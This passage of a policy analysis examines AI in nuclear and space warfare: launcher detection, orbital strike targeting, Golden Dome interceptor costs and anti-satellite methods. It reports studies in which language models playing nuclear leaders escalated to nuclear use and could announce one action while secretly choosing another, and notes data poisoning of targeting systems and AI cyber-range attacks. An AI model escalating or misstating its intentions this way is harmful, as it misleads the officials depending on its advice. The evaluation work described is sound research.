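Hiding launchers is much cheaper. Crews can string netting over roads, park in tunnels and under bridges, make short moves at night or under cloud, and use decoy trucks. In the example above, a decoy that produces the same radar image and radio signals as a launcher passes every test the launcher passes. With four such decoys for each launcher, the attacker can never be more than 20 percent sure that any one truck is a launcher, however many more images of the same kind it collects. In a war, the defender could also attack satellites and move its launchers through the resulting gaps in coverage.

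The attacker also has to find nearly all of the launchers. If its sensors have an independent 99 percent chance of finding each of 100 launchers, the chance that they find all of them is only 37 percent.

### Why submarines are harder

Seawater blocks nearly all the radio waves and light that satellites use to detect objects on land. Submarine hunters therefore depend mainly on sound, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, the ocean distorts it, and commercial shipping adds more background noise every year.

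AI might help find submarines by combining sonar with weaker clues. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a faint wake that satellite radar can pick up. Underwater drones could patrol continuously and pass on what they detect. But most have limited endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Covering even part of an ocean would take a huge number of them, and some would have to work in waters where the other side could find and sabotage them.

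A submarine moves slowly, but a searcher may lose track of it for a long time. One day after contact is lost, a submarine travelling at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 km². Its owner can enlarge the search by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A study by Tom Stefanick, cited by Winter-Levy, concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

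Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. China's submarines have similar problems today, so China has more reason than the United States to worry about better detection. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a country could become less confident in its ability to retaliate if a rival could reliably locate its submerged missile submarines.

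### AI on the side of the hider

People have long predicted a transparent battlefield. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force expected that, in the first quarter of the 21st century, it would become possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". That period has ended, and mobile launchers are still hard to find.

Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, quotes several specialists who think AI will finally make this possible. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control negotiator, fears that ubiquitous sensors and better data analysis are making missiles and submarines vulnerable. Paul Bracken expects AI to deliver the long-promised "splendid situational awareness" by combining data from many sensors. James Johnson thinks AI could make hunting mobile nuclear forces faster, cheaper and more effective. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* goes further, arguing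 that existing systems can already detect road-mobile launchers. However, detecting some launchers is much easier than knowing where all of them are at once.

Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), the book Lin was reviewing, gives two reasons to doubt that more data will solve the problem. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. Second, deciding which data to ignore requires a theory of what the enemy is doing, and that theory cannot come from the data because the data is what is in doubt.

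Geist's other reason comes from computer science. Each new report has to be fitted together with all the others, and if each may be true or false, every added report doubles the number of possible combinations. Thirty reports allow about a billion combinations, and sixty allow about a billion billion. Faster computers cannot keep up with that growth for long.

This second argument is weaker. As Lin explains, it applies to the worst possible case, which a military may rarely face. Software can also look for an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing. An attacker needs a list of launchers, not a complete understanding of the battlefield, and can rule out most of the combinations quickly.

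False data is a more serious obstacle, and AI can help produce it. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines", which Insight Turkey describes as deception systems that use AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. *Military Deception* (2019), an essay in War on the Rocks, discusses an AI-generated picture that looks like an ordinary room until the viewer tries to name anything in it. The essay suggests that armed forces could create similar confusion with decoys, fake radio traffic and arrangements of real equipment.

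When a country uses AI to find targets, the side hiding them can also attack the AI itself. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that carefully altered data can make an image-recognition system give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that an enemy can tamper with the examples a system learns from. Winter-Levy suggests that a country that expects rivals to watch its missile tests could make the tests misleading, so that the rivals' software learns the wrong lessons.

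The hider also has the advantage of knowing its own launchers and being able to test its disguises on them. It can simulate an attack, see which launchers the software finds, and change its methods. The attacker has to guess what has changed. Lin, following Geist, therefore expects AI to be most useful to the hider.

That is probably right for a country that is on alert and has had time to prepare. It is less convincing for launchers parked in known garrisons, or for a country whose rival improves faster than it can respond. Lalwani acknowledges that very rapid AI progress "could really change the calculus". Much of the case she and Winter-Levy make in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, depends on how sure an attacker has to be. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons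 are, and asks whether the president would believe it.

A rival government may be less sceptical than the president. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the risks countries take with AI depend on their beliefs about its progress as well as the progress itself. A country may therefore react as if its launchers were visible because it wrongly thinks they are.

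### Assigning weapons to targets

Controlling hundreds of weapons in orbit is a different problem from finding targets, because the owner knows exactly where the weapons are but they are always moving. A weapon 500 km up crosses the ground at about 7.1 km/s. If it can hit targets up to 3,000 km from the point beneath it, a given target stays within its reach for at most 14 minutes on each pass, so any plan matching weapons to targets quickly goes out of date.

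Battle management software must continually calculate which weapons can reach which targets, how likely each is to succeed, and when each must begin its deorbit burn. For all the weapons to land at the same time, some must begin their descent well before others.

Finding the best one-to-one match between weapons and targets does not require advanced AI. Twenty weapons can be paired with 20 targets in about 2.4 billion billion ways, but mathematicians worked out in the 1950s how to find the best pairing without trying them all, and an ordinary laptop can do it almost instantly.

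The problem is harder when several weapons can attack the same target and any of them may fail. Let vⱼ be the value of target j, and let pᵢⱼ be the chance that weapon i destroys it. The software tries to minimise the value that survives:

Σⱼ vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

The product includes only the weapons sent to target j. No known fast method always finds the best answer, but a simple program that repeatedly adds the most useful remaining pairing of weapon and target always achieves at least half the best possible expected result, and usually does much better.

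Advanced AI matters more for producing the formula's inputs. A person or a program has to decide whether an object is a launcher, whether the first weapon destroyed it, and how much each target is worth. If the software misidentifies a fuel truck as a launcher, the optimiser will assign the best available weapon to the truck.

### Where a person can still decide

A commander can easily stop an orbital strike until the first deorbit burn. After that, the weapon cannot return to orbit. Its owner might still be able to disarm it or steer it into the sea, but only until plasma blocks its radio, and a fast descent takes just a few minutes. Bombers can turn around much later in an attack.

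If an officer spends 30 seconds checking each target, 20 targets take ten minutes, which is most of the time a weapon stays within reach. Checking 200 would take 100 minutes, longer than a full orbit. Several officers could share the work, but they would all depend on much the same data.

Officers can check bridges, power stations and other fixed targets weeks ahead, because the attacker chooses when to strike. But every minute spent checking a mobile launcher enlarges the area where the truck could be. A five-minute review would raise the minimum number of warheads in the earlier table from two to five. A country that wants to hunt launchers from orbit will therefore be tempted to approve a type of target in advance and let software identify the individual trucks.

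People would then formally control the attack without having checked whether each target was real. Horowitz and colleagues also worried that automated systems could leave leaders with fewer options in a crisis. An attack plan in which each burn depends on the timing of the others would be hard to change at the last minute.

### What militaries say they have

There is fairly little public information about AI in military space systems. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, Whiting (2026) told the Senate that his command had approved a new concept for controlling its forces in space and had strengthened its data fusion, AI and machine learning. He said that recent war games had confirmed such concepts, but did not say what the software decides or how often it is wrong. The command's sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 missile launches around the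 world in 2025, so it has a lot of data on ordinary launches.

Whiting said China has more than 1,300 active satellites, including over 500 for surveillance. He described them as part of a "kill chain" aimed at American and allied forces in the Indo-Pacific. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. He did not say how much of the chain uses AI. He also said China was still developing a FOBS.

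China's use of 500 satellites to follow American ships and aircraft is evidence that it could build the sensing part of an orbital strike system. It doesn't show that China could find submerged submarines, or that China or the United States has software that could direct a large orbital attack.

### Computers in orbit

Some of the computing may soon move into space. Forethought reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit. Google plans to put its own AI chips on satellites. In early 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, reports that the start-up Starcloud is running an advanced Nvidia AI chip in orbit and plans a constellation of 88,000 satellites.

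Most orbital data centre projects are commercial, and companies want them mainly for cheap solar power. Computing in orbit would also be useful to militaries. A surveillance satellite with enough computing power could examine its own pictures and send down only the coordinates of a suspicious truck. A 10-gigabyte image takes 80 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link, while the coordinates take almost no time. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) describes orbital data centres as part of Golden Dome and says that SpaceX is building nearly every layer of the system.

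Putting computers in orbit is useful mainly because it reduces the amount of data that must be sent and lets the system keep working after an enemy has destroyed the ground stations. It saves little time, since a radio signal can travel halfway around the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second and a descent takes minutes.

A system that can work without support from the ground is also harder to stop. Leicht points out that a government can send troops into a data centre on land or cut off its electricity, but can do neither in space. It would have to rely on its legal power over the owner or shoot down its own country's satellites. He wants governments to require remote shutdown systems before companies launch much AI computing power, perhaps including a "dead man's switch" that turns the computers off if contact is lost. For a weapon, the safest equivalent is a rule that it stays in orbit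 if it loses contact, but a military that expects an enemy to jam its links may not want that rule.

Forethought expects orbital data centres to be a small part of the world's computing until at least 2030. Its analysis suggests that slow links between satellites will at first limit these data centres to running existing AI models rather than training new ones. A targeting system only needs to run models, and a few hundred military satellites could matter well before orbital data centres become profitable.

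### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Even if people make every decision, they may use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise intelligence or suggest options. Two large studies in 2026 tested how these models behave in imaginary nuclear crises.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced its intended action. It then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The chosen action did not have to match the announcement. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive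 one and informed only the side that had chosen it.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on more models. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country the model was advising and some of the wording turned these into 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

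The results look very different:

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals or threats | Both sides signalled in 95% of games | 8% to 22% of escalation answers, depending on the model |
| Nuclear use | 64% to 86% of each model's games | Under 2% of escalation answers for every model |
| All-out nuclear war | Chosen deliberately once; two more cases followed accidents | Not a separate option |

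Part of the difference comes from what the studies count. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, and a game counts if a nuclear weapon is used on any turn. A model with a 2 percent chance of using one on each turn would do so in about a quarter of 15-turn games. To do so in 80 percent of them, it would need a chance of about 10 percent per turn, so the game's design probably also made the models more aggressive. The game had a winner and a loser, and one of the leaders was written as a risk-taker.

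In Payne's paper, the category behind the 95 percent figure starts with alerts and posturing, which are milder than a threat to strike. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the figure as models threatening nuclear strikes, which could easily mislead readers.

The effect of deadlines is more relevant to orbital weapons. In games with no time limit, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one game out of six. It used them in all eight games with a deadline. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. A known final turn also differs from a few minutes of warning. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model cautious in ordinary tests will stay cautious under time pressure.

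None of the models made a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to back down only a quarter of the time.

The main problem Jensen and colleagues found was inconsistency. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked only once would not know how much of the answer was chance. Models also chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, but about 10 percent when advising the United States. That difference may be partly reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

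Both studies have serious limits. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, wrote every question in English and did not let the models negotiate or ask for more information. Payne ran only 21 games. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones, and a military system would have its own instructions, data and training. They are therefore weak evidence about what a government's software would recommend, but good evidence that a government should test its own system many times and with small changes to the question.

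RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's most important effect will be on how people think about escalation, not on launch decisions. These results could plausibly have that effect, because a staff that sees nuclear threats on every list of options may come to regard them as normal.

### Breaking into command networks

AI could also help an attacker break into the networks that control weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. Experts build weaknesses into each network, and the model has to exploit them one after another without human help.

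A nuclear power's network would be harder to attack than AISI's ranges. AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders, lack the defensive software of a well-protected real network and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Setting off an alarm would be an intruder's main worry in a nuclear command network, because a government that detected the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was about to begin.

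AI's cyber abilities have improved very fast. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains since the institute began testing. These abilities will not stay with a few companies, because models that anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones, as the article's title indicates.

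Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that American nuclear command depends on more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. She and Winter-Levy consider cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, though they expect defenders to use AI too. Some of the systems use different software, and some may not be digital. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, so it has to use a copy built from incomplete information.

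Having several ways to send an order helps a great deal if they are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each one. The chance of disabling all of them is 59 percent if there are five and 35 percent if there are ten. But if all ten share software with the same flaw, one successful attack may disable them all.

Even a partly successful cyberattack could matter. Winter-Levy thinks it might delay a response while other weapons arrive. The institute's tests do not show that anyone can do this to a nuclear power, but given the pace of improvement, governments have good reason to recheck the ordinary military networks connected to their nuclear systems.

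A country with weapons in orbit would also have to defend the network that controls them. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe by attacking the system that managed the modems, not the satellite itself. A similar attack on an orbital arsenal's network could stop the weapons from receiving orders, and an enemy who could impersonate their owner might be able to order a strike.

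### How much faster could new weapons arrive?

AI is already speeding up some kinds of research. AI companies use it to write much of their own code. Pimpale cites tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that show exponential growth in the length of software tasks models can complete. He adds that models have begun to make discoveries in mathematics and physics.

Weapons research includes a lot of software work, such as guidance and simulation, and AI should help there first. Pimpale also expects it to help with electronics, project management and eventually mechanical design. He attributes current models' poor reasoning about physical objects to a lack of training data, and thinks companies will fix that if it becomes worth paying for.

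Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are more doubtful about how quickly such abilities will change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones.

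Their distinction applies here. Engineers can check whether software guides a weapon to a simulated target, but no one can check in advance whether a list of hidden launchers is complete or how a frightened government will respond to an attack. Their view implies that AI should improve individual weapons sooner than it makes anyone confident enough to use them in a first strike.

Organisations sometimes move quickly when they are frightened or well funded. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. Slow military purchasing therefore won't protect permanently, though even that project had to build huge factories and wait for them to produce uranium and plutonium.

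### What testing, factories and launch sites still limit

Speeding up one part of a project helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Pimpale applies it to weapons research. Suppose a new weapon takes four years of design and software work, then six years of building and testing. If AI makes the design and software work ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years instead of ten. If AI did that work instantly, the project would still take six years.

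AI could shorten the other six years by suggesting better experiments or making some unnecessary. But an orbital weapon has to survive launch, years in a vacuum and the heat of re-entry, and its owner needs evidence that it can. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon works at least 95 percent of the time, an engineer needs 59 successful tests in a row, or 299 to show 99 percent reliability with the same confidence. Ground tests of parts and good simulations would reduce the number of flights needed, but engineers would still have to check the simulations against flights.

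Factory capacity is another limit. SpaceX has discussed eventually building about 365 Starships a year, but Forethought's slow scenario has only 18 Starships by 2031, and its fast scenario has at least 48 by early 2028. A country in a hurry could put up factory buildings quickly. Tesla opened five large factories between 2016 and 2022, and finished the one in Shanghai in 168 working days. But the country would also need trained workers and suppliers able to make thousands of identical rocket motors and heat shields.

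How often rockets can fly may matter even more. Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026, and its 15th flight was in November. At roughly four flights a year, the eight launches needed for 370 conventional weapons would take two years, and the 200 needed for 10,000 weapons would take 50. In Forethought's slow scenario, 18 Starships that each need six days between flights together fly about 1,100 times a year, enough to launch all 10,000 weapons in under ten weeks. SpaceX hopes to fly each Starship three times a day, but its fastest turnaround so far, with the smaller Falcon, is nine days.

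Other countries are further behind. China's Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tonnes, is due to fly between 2030 and 2033. New launch sites take a long time to build and, according to Leicht, permits take even longer. A government could waive the permits in an emergency, but rivals can watch launch sites from orbit and count the launches.

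## Interceptors in orbit and their vulnerability to attack

The United States is the country closest to putting thousands of weapons in orbit, and those weapons would be interceptors. Interceptors can't destroy a city, but they could change the result of a nuclear first strike, so rivals don't regard them as purely defensive.

### A shield against a weakened enemy

Few specialists expect interceptors to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack. Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that this will not be possible for the foreseeable future, because the defence would have to destroy hundreds or thousands of missiles or warheads travelling among decoys. They say the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seven decades without showing that it could intercept even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear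 attack.

A smaller attack might be easier to stop. Lamb and Grego list several smaller attacks that some experts want to defend against, including an accidental launch, a North Korean attack and a "ragged retaliation", the response of a country that has already lost most of its missiles. China fears that its own retaliation would be ragged.

In the earlier example, a first strike left the victim with 20 of its 400 warheads. If these are on ten missiles, a constellation that can engage ten missiles at once might engage all of them, though it would have been nearly useless against the original force of 200. The constellation would therefore protect a country far more if it struck first than if it waited.

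This example may overstate the shield's effectiveness, because the surviving missiles might all be in one place. Lamb and Grego estimate that one Russian submarine carries 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. If the attacker missed that submarine, a defence built for ten missiles would let six through, carrying nearly 40 warheads. But the victim can't count on the attacker missing a submarine, and it has to decide how many missiles to build before it knows how well the shield works.

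### How an interceptor would hit a rising missile

A space-based interceptor is a satellite that carries a small rocket with a kill vehicle on the front. According to *How Golden Dome’s space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026), other satellites would detect a missile's launch and send the missile's path to the interceptor. The interceptor's rocket would then fire, and the kill vehicle would ram the missile, ideally while the missile's engines are still burning.

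A missile's boost phase lasts three to five minutes. During that time the missile is very bright and still in one piece, and it has not yet released any decoys. Interceptors on land or ships usually can't get close enough in time, since Russia and China can launch from deep inside their territory.

The defender loses part of those few minutes before it can fire. Clouds may hide a missile until it is 7 km up, which takes a solid-fuel missile about 30 seconds and a liquid-fuel one about 45. Software or people then need time to work out where it is going. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, an FPRI study (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026), considers total delays of 15, 30 and 45 seconds. The shortest delay would require better sensors and highly automated battle management, and would leave people practically no time to decide. Such a system might shoot at a peaceful space launch. If one had been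 guarding against launches from northern Norway in 1995, it might have shot down the research rocket that alarmed Yeltsin, before anyone could identify it.

An interceptor can also destroy a missile's booster without destroying the warhead, which may then fall short and explode in another country. To prevent this, the interceptor usually has to arrive at least several seconds before the engines stop. If it arrives after the missile has begun releasing warheads, those already released continue to their targets.

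### How many interceptors each threat requires

Lair and colleagues revived a method that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. Canavan and Teller were arguing for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan to put thousands of small interceptors in orbit. The government cancelled the plan in 1993.

The method begins with how far an interceptor can fly before it is too late. That distance sets the absentee ratio, as it does for strike weapons. The figures that Lair and colleagues give follow this formula:

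N = n × 4R² sin L / (v(t − d) + p)²

N is the number of interceptors in orbit, and n is the number of missiles launched together. R is the Earth's radius, and L is the most northerly latitude the constellation must cover. The interceptor flies at speed v. The missile is vulnerable for t seconds after launch, and the defender takes d seconds to fire. The radius of the area the missiles are launched from is p.

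If North Korea launches four missiles that burn for 100 seconds and the defender fires after 30 seconds, an interceptor flying at 4 km/s can travel up to 280 km in the 70 seconds that remain. With interceptors spread over all latitudes up to North Korea's northern border, the defender needs about 1,410 in orbit for each one in range, or about 5,650 for four missiles.

Lair and colleagues apply the method to three threats. The table gives their results for a 4 km/s interceptor, which they consider the most feasible, and a 30-second delay.

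| Threat | Missiles launched together | Time available after launch | Interceptors | Initial cost | Yearly cost of replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean mobile launchers | 4 | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Chinese silo field at Hami | 110 | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| Russian field of Sarmat missiles | 34 | 345 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

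For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation today, has about 10,500 satellites. These totals allow only one interceptor per missile, so a defender who wanted a second shot would need twice as many.

Depending on the interceptor's speed and the delay, the number of interceptors needed ranges from 958 to 9,141 for the North Korean case and from 5,950 to 33,007 for the Chinese one. The missile's burn time matters at least as much. Lair and colleagues chose a missile that burns for 100 seconds to show the effect of a fast burn, though they say North Korea may not be able to build one yet. American officials reported that North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burned for 289 seconds. Using that burn time in the same formula reduces the requirement from about 5,650 interceptors to about 410.

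But the attacker controls the burn time. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile that burns out in 100 seconds need be only 5 percent heavier than a slower-burning one. A report to an American panel in the 1980s reportedly found that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 60 seconds by giving up less than a fifth of its payload. Against four missiles that fast, the formula requires more than 30,000 interceptors.

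The Russian constellation looks cheap because Lair and colleagues let the interceptors arrive up to 100 seconds after Sarmat's engines stop. By then the missile could have released most of its warheads. If the interceptors had to arrive before the engines stopped, the total would roughly double, to about 5,500. (At one point the study's text puts the cost of a doubled anti-Sarmat constellation at about $4 billion, but its own table implies nearly $23 billion.)

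An interceptor that hits Sarmat this early would also defend against FOBS, because it would reach the missile before the paths over the North Pole, over the South Pole and into orbit diverge very far. This is the best military argument for interceptors in orbit, at least against an attacker that still uses slow-burning rockets.

### What an interceptor costs

Lair and colleagues assume that each interceptor costs $1.3 million, based on the lowest estimates for Brilliant Pebbles. They call this figure unlikely but chose it to be generous to the defender. An SM-3 Block IIA, the current ship-launched interceptor, costs nearly $30 million.

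The assumptions about launch costs are less favorable. At the Falcon 9's commercial price of about $4,200 per kilogram, launching each 715 kg satellite costs $3 million, more than twice the price of the interceptor. At Starship's possible cost of $93 per kilogram, launching each satellite would cost about $66,000, and the whole constellation would cost less than a third of what it would with Falcon 9.

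The low interceptor price is probably the bigger error. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes each satellite costs $22 million. At that price, the constellation facing Hami would cost about $600 billion instead of $118 billion, even if SpaceX launched it for free.

In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a national missile defence that did roughly what President Trump ordered in January 2025 would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit account for 60 percent of this. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, CBO calculated that it would take 7,800 satellites to keep 20 interceptors always within reach of a launch site, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Each satellite would last about five years, so the United States would have to buy around 30,000 over the 20 years. Buying and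 running them would cost $743 billion.

CBO assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, which makes launching less than 5 percent of the cost of the interceptor layer. Cheaper rockets would therefore save very little, but Pimpale expects AI to help produce cheaper interceptors, which would save a great deal.

Other estimates differ mostly because the analysts set different requirements. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute calculated that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth, according to Scoles, though at times there would be only one or none. Defense One (2026) put the requirement at several thousand if at least two must always be able to reach a single missile that burns for three minutes, and at hundreds of thousands for a full Russian or Chinese attack. CBO's estimate of 7,800 for 20 shots is fairly optimistic by comparison.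 Lair and colleagues infer from their own modelling that CBO assumed a delay of only about 15 seconds.

### The Pentagon's $185 billion

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says it will cost $185 billion and has rejected the outside estimates. In May he told a conference that CBO was "not estimating what we're building" and had multiplied old technology across the whole country (Breaking Defense, 2026). He also said that CBO never came and asked (Defense One, 2026).

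CBO gives a different account. Its director for national security analysis, David Mosher, said in August that the Pentagon had refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Guetlein's design may well differ from CBO's, as he says, but he has kept most of it secret, citing the threat from foreign intelligence, so outsiders cannot check whether it would do what the president ordered.

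The two figures also cover different periods. Guetlein's $185 billion covers ten years, or $18.5 billion a year, while CBO's total covers 20, or about $60 billion a year. Defense One (2026) reported that CBO said its total would drop to $448 billion without the interceptors in orbit, or about $22 billion a year, which is close to Guetlein's figure. Spending would vary from year to year, and CBO suggested that some purchases might come out of other budgets. Still, the simplest explanation for most of the gap is that $185 billion doesn't buy a large constellation of interceptors.

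In April, Guetlein told lawmakers that if boost-phase interception from space is "not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it", according to Aviation Week. Trump's original order said the system would include space-based boost-phase interceptors.

### What exists so far

Guetlein described two stages in September 2026. The first should be complete by 2028 and will connect existing weapons and sensors. Its priorities are defending against a surprise attack on American leaders and an attack by a "rogue nation" such as North Korea. The second should be complete by 2035 and will add new technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

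Protecting leaders first makes sense because a disguised FOBS might give little warning. But the first stage depends on existing weapons, and Wright and Fetter found that none of them works well against a warhead orbiting at 120 km.

The orbital interceptors are at an early stage of development. In August, Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests. According to the Arms Control Association, these tests involved sending data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrating propulsion, though requirements varied by company. In flight tests beginning in 2027, each company will have to launch an interceptor to a chosen location in space, which is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that succeeds and another $40 million to the first.

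The programme office has also tested the command software several times. Marcia Holmes, Guetlein's deputy, said the software "passed with flying colors", but few details are public (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

Funding may be a more immediate problem than technology. Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in orbit. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for another $17.5 billion, but it wanted all except $398 million to come from a special budget bill, and the Senate's majority leader now thinks that bill is unlikely to provide the money. In November, senators on the defence spending committee proposed $9.4 billion through the normal budget instead, and asked for an independent cost estimate. Holmes said that week that she was not worried, though Guetlein had warned in August that the funding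 dispute put the programme at risk.

### Could an interceptor strike the ground?

An interceptor built to hit missiles in space would burn up if it dived at a city. Its kill vehicle consists of fuel tanks, small thrusters and an infrared sensor, with no heat shield. Even the thin air at 120 km can blind the sensors on today's American kill vehicles. A vehicle built for re-entry needs a heat shield, a shape that stays stable in the air and navigation that works through the plasma blackout.

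Little of an interceptor would be left to do damage on the ground. Lair and colleagues use Wright's estimate that a kill vehicle weighs about 30 kg without its fuel and tanks. Even if all of that somehow reached the ground at 3 km/s, it would have the energy of roughly 30 kg of TNT, less than a tenth of the explosive in a Tomahawk's warhead.

The rest of the satellite would be more useful to someone building a bomb. In the same estimates, the interceptor's booster weighs 415 kg and accelerates a fuelled 95 kg kill vehicle to 4 km/s. Suppose the booster has two stages and a propellant similar to the one in Wright and Fetter's calculations. If an engineer replaced the kill vehicle with their 200 kg nuclear warhead, the booster could still change the warhead's velocity by about 2.7 km/s, more than the 1.5 km/s needed to descend from 400 km in under five minutes. The satellite would weigh about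 820 kg instead of 715 kg.

An American president could not turn an existing interceptor into an orbital bomb with a software update. To hide bombs among real interceptors, American engineers would have to build them as bombs from the start, with re-entry vehicles.

Chinese and Russian officials have tended to object to Golden Dome more broadly. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly described it as deeply destabilising, partly because it would put weapons in orbit. Later that month China's foreign ministry called the plan strongly offensive and said it would increase the risk of space becoming a battlefield. Both complaints could be correct even if no interceptor can reach the ground.

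In the 1980s, the Soviet Union argued that American missile defenses in orbit could also strike targets on Earth. It wanted to ban "space-strike weapons", a term that covered weapons able to hit Earth from orbit as well as those meant for missiles and satellites. The worry had more basis then than it does now, because the United States was also studying powerful lasers in orbit. Some kinds of laser light pass through the atmosphere, while a metal kill vehicle doesn't.

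An interceptor's easiest target would be another satellite, because a satellite follows a steady path for years, while the interceptor has only a few minutes to hit a missile. Chinese or Russian planners would therefore have reason to want a way to destroy the interceptor, even if they didn't believe there were hidden bombs in orbit.

### Ways to attack a satellite

A satellite is hard to hide, unlike a mobile missile launcher, which can take cover under a bridge. Anyone with a good radar or telescope can calculate a satellite's path days ahead, and dodging an attack uses up its fuel.

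In the 1980s, the Soviet scientists who planned a response to American missile defence listed most of the ways to attack such a system. These included fast missiles launched from the ground, powerful lasers and "space mines", which are satellites that wait near their target and explode. Lair and colleagues report that Chinese officials later said they would copy this Soviet approach.

| Method | Known example | Likely effect on a large constellation |
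|---|---|---|
| Jamming or hacking the radio links | Russia's attack on satellite modems in 2022 | May stop many weapons at once, but leaves them intact |
| Dazzling sensors with a laser | Russia's truck-mounted Peresvet, deployed with at least five missile divisions by 2019 | Blinds satellites as they pass over, perhaps permanently |
| Approaching and grabbing | China's SJ-21, which has a grappling arm | Slow, and removes one satellite at a time |
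| Ramming with a missile from the ground | Tests by China in 2007 and Russia in 2021 | Destroys one satellite per hit and scatters debris |
| Nuclear explosion | The American Starfish Prime test in 1962 | Damages satellites across low Earth orbit, over weeks or months |

North Korea may also acquire anti-satellite weapons. In February 2026 its ruling party set a goal of developing "special assets" for attacking enemy satellites. Ramming a satellite takes precise sensors that North Korea may lack, so Lair and colleagues would not be surprised if it chose a nuclear warhead, which doesn't need a direct hit.

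American officials have sometimes made the threat sound more advanced than their examples suggest. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said in February 2026 that adversaries "have already put interceptors in space". When TWZ asked what he meant, a spokesperson mentioned anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground and from aircraft, along with SJ-21. Only SJ-21 is stationed in space, and it is best known for towing a dead Chinese satellite out of the way in 2022.

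### The American disclosure

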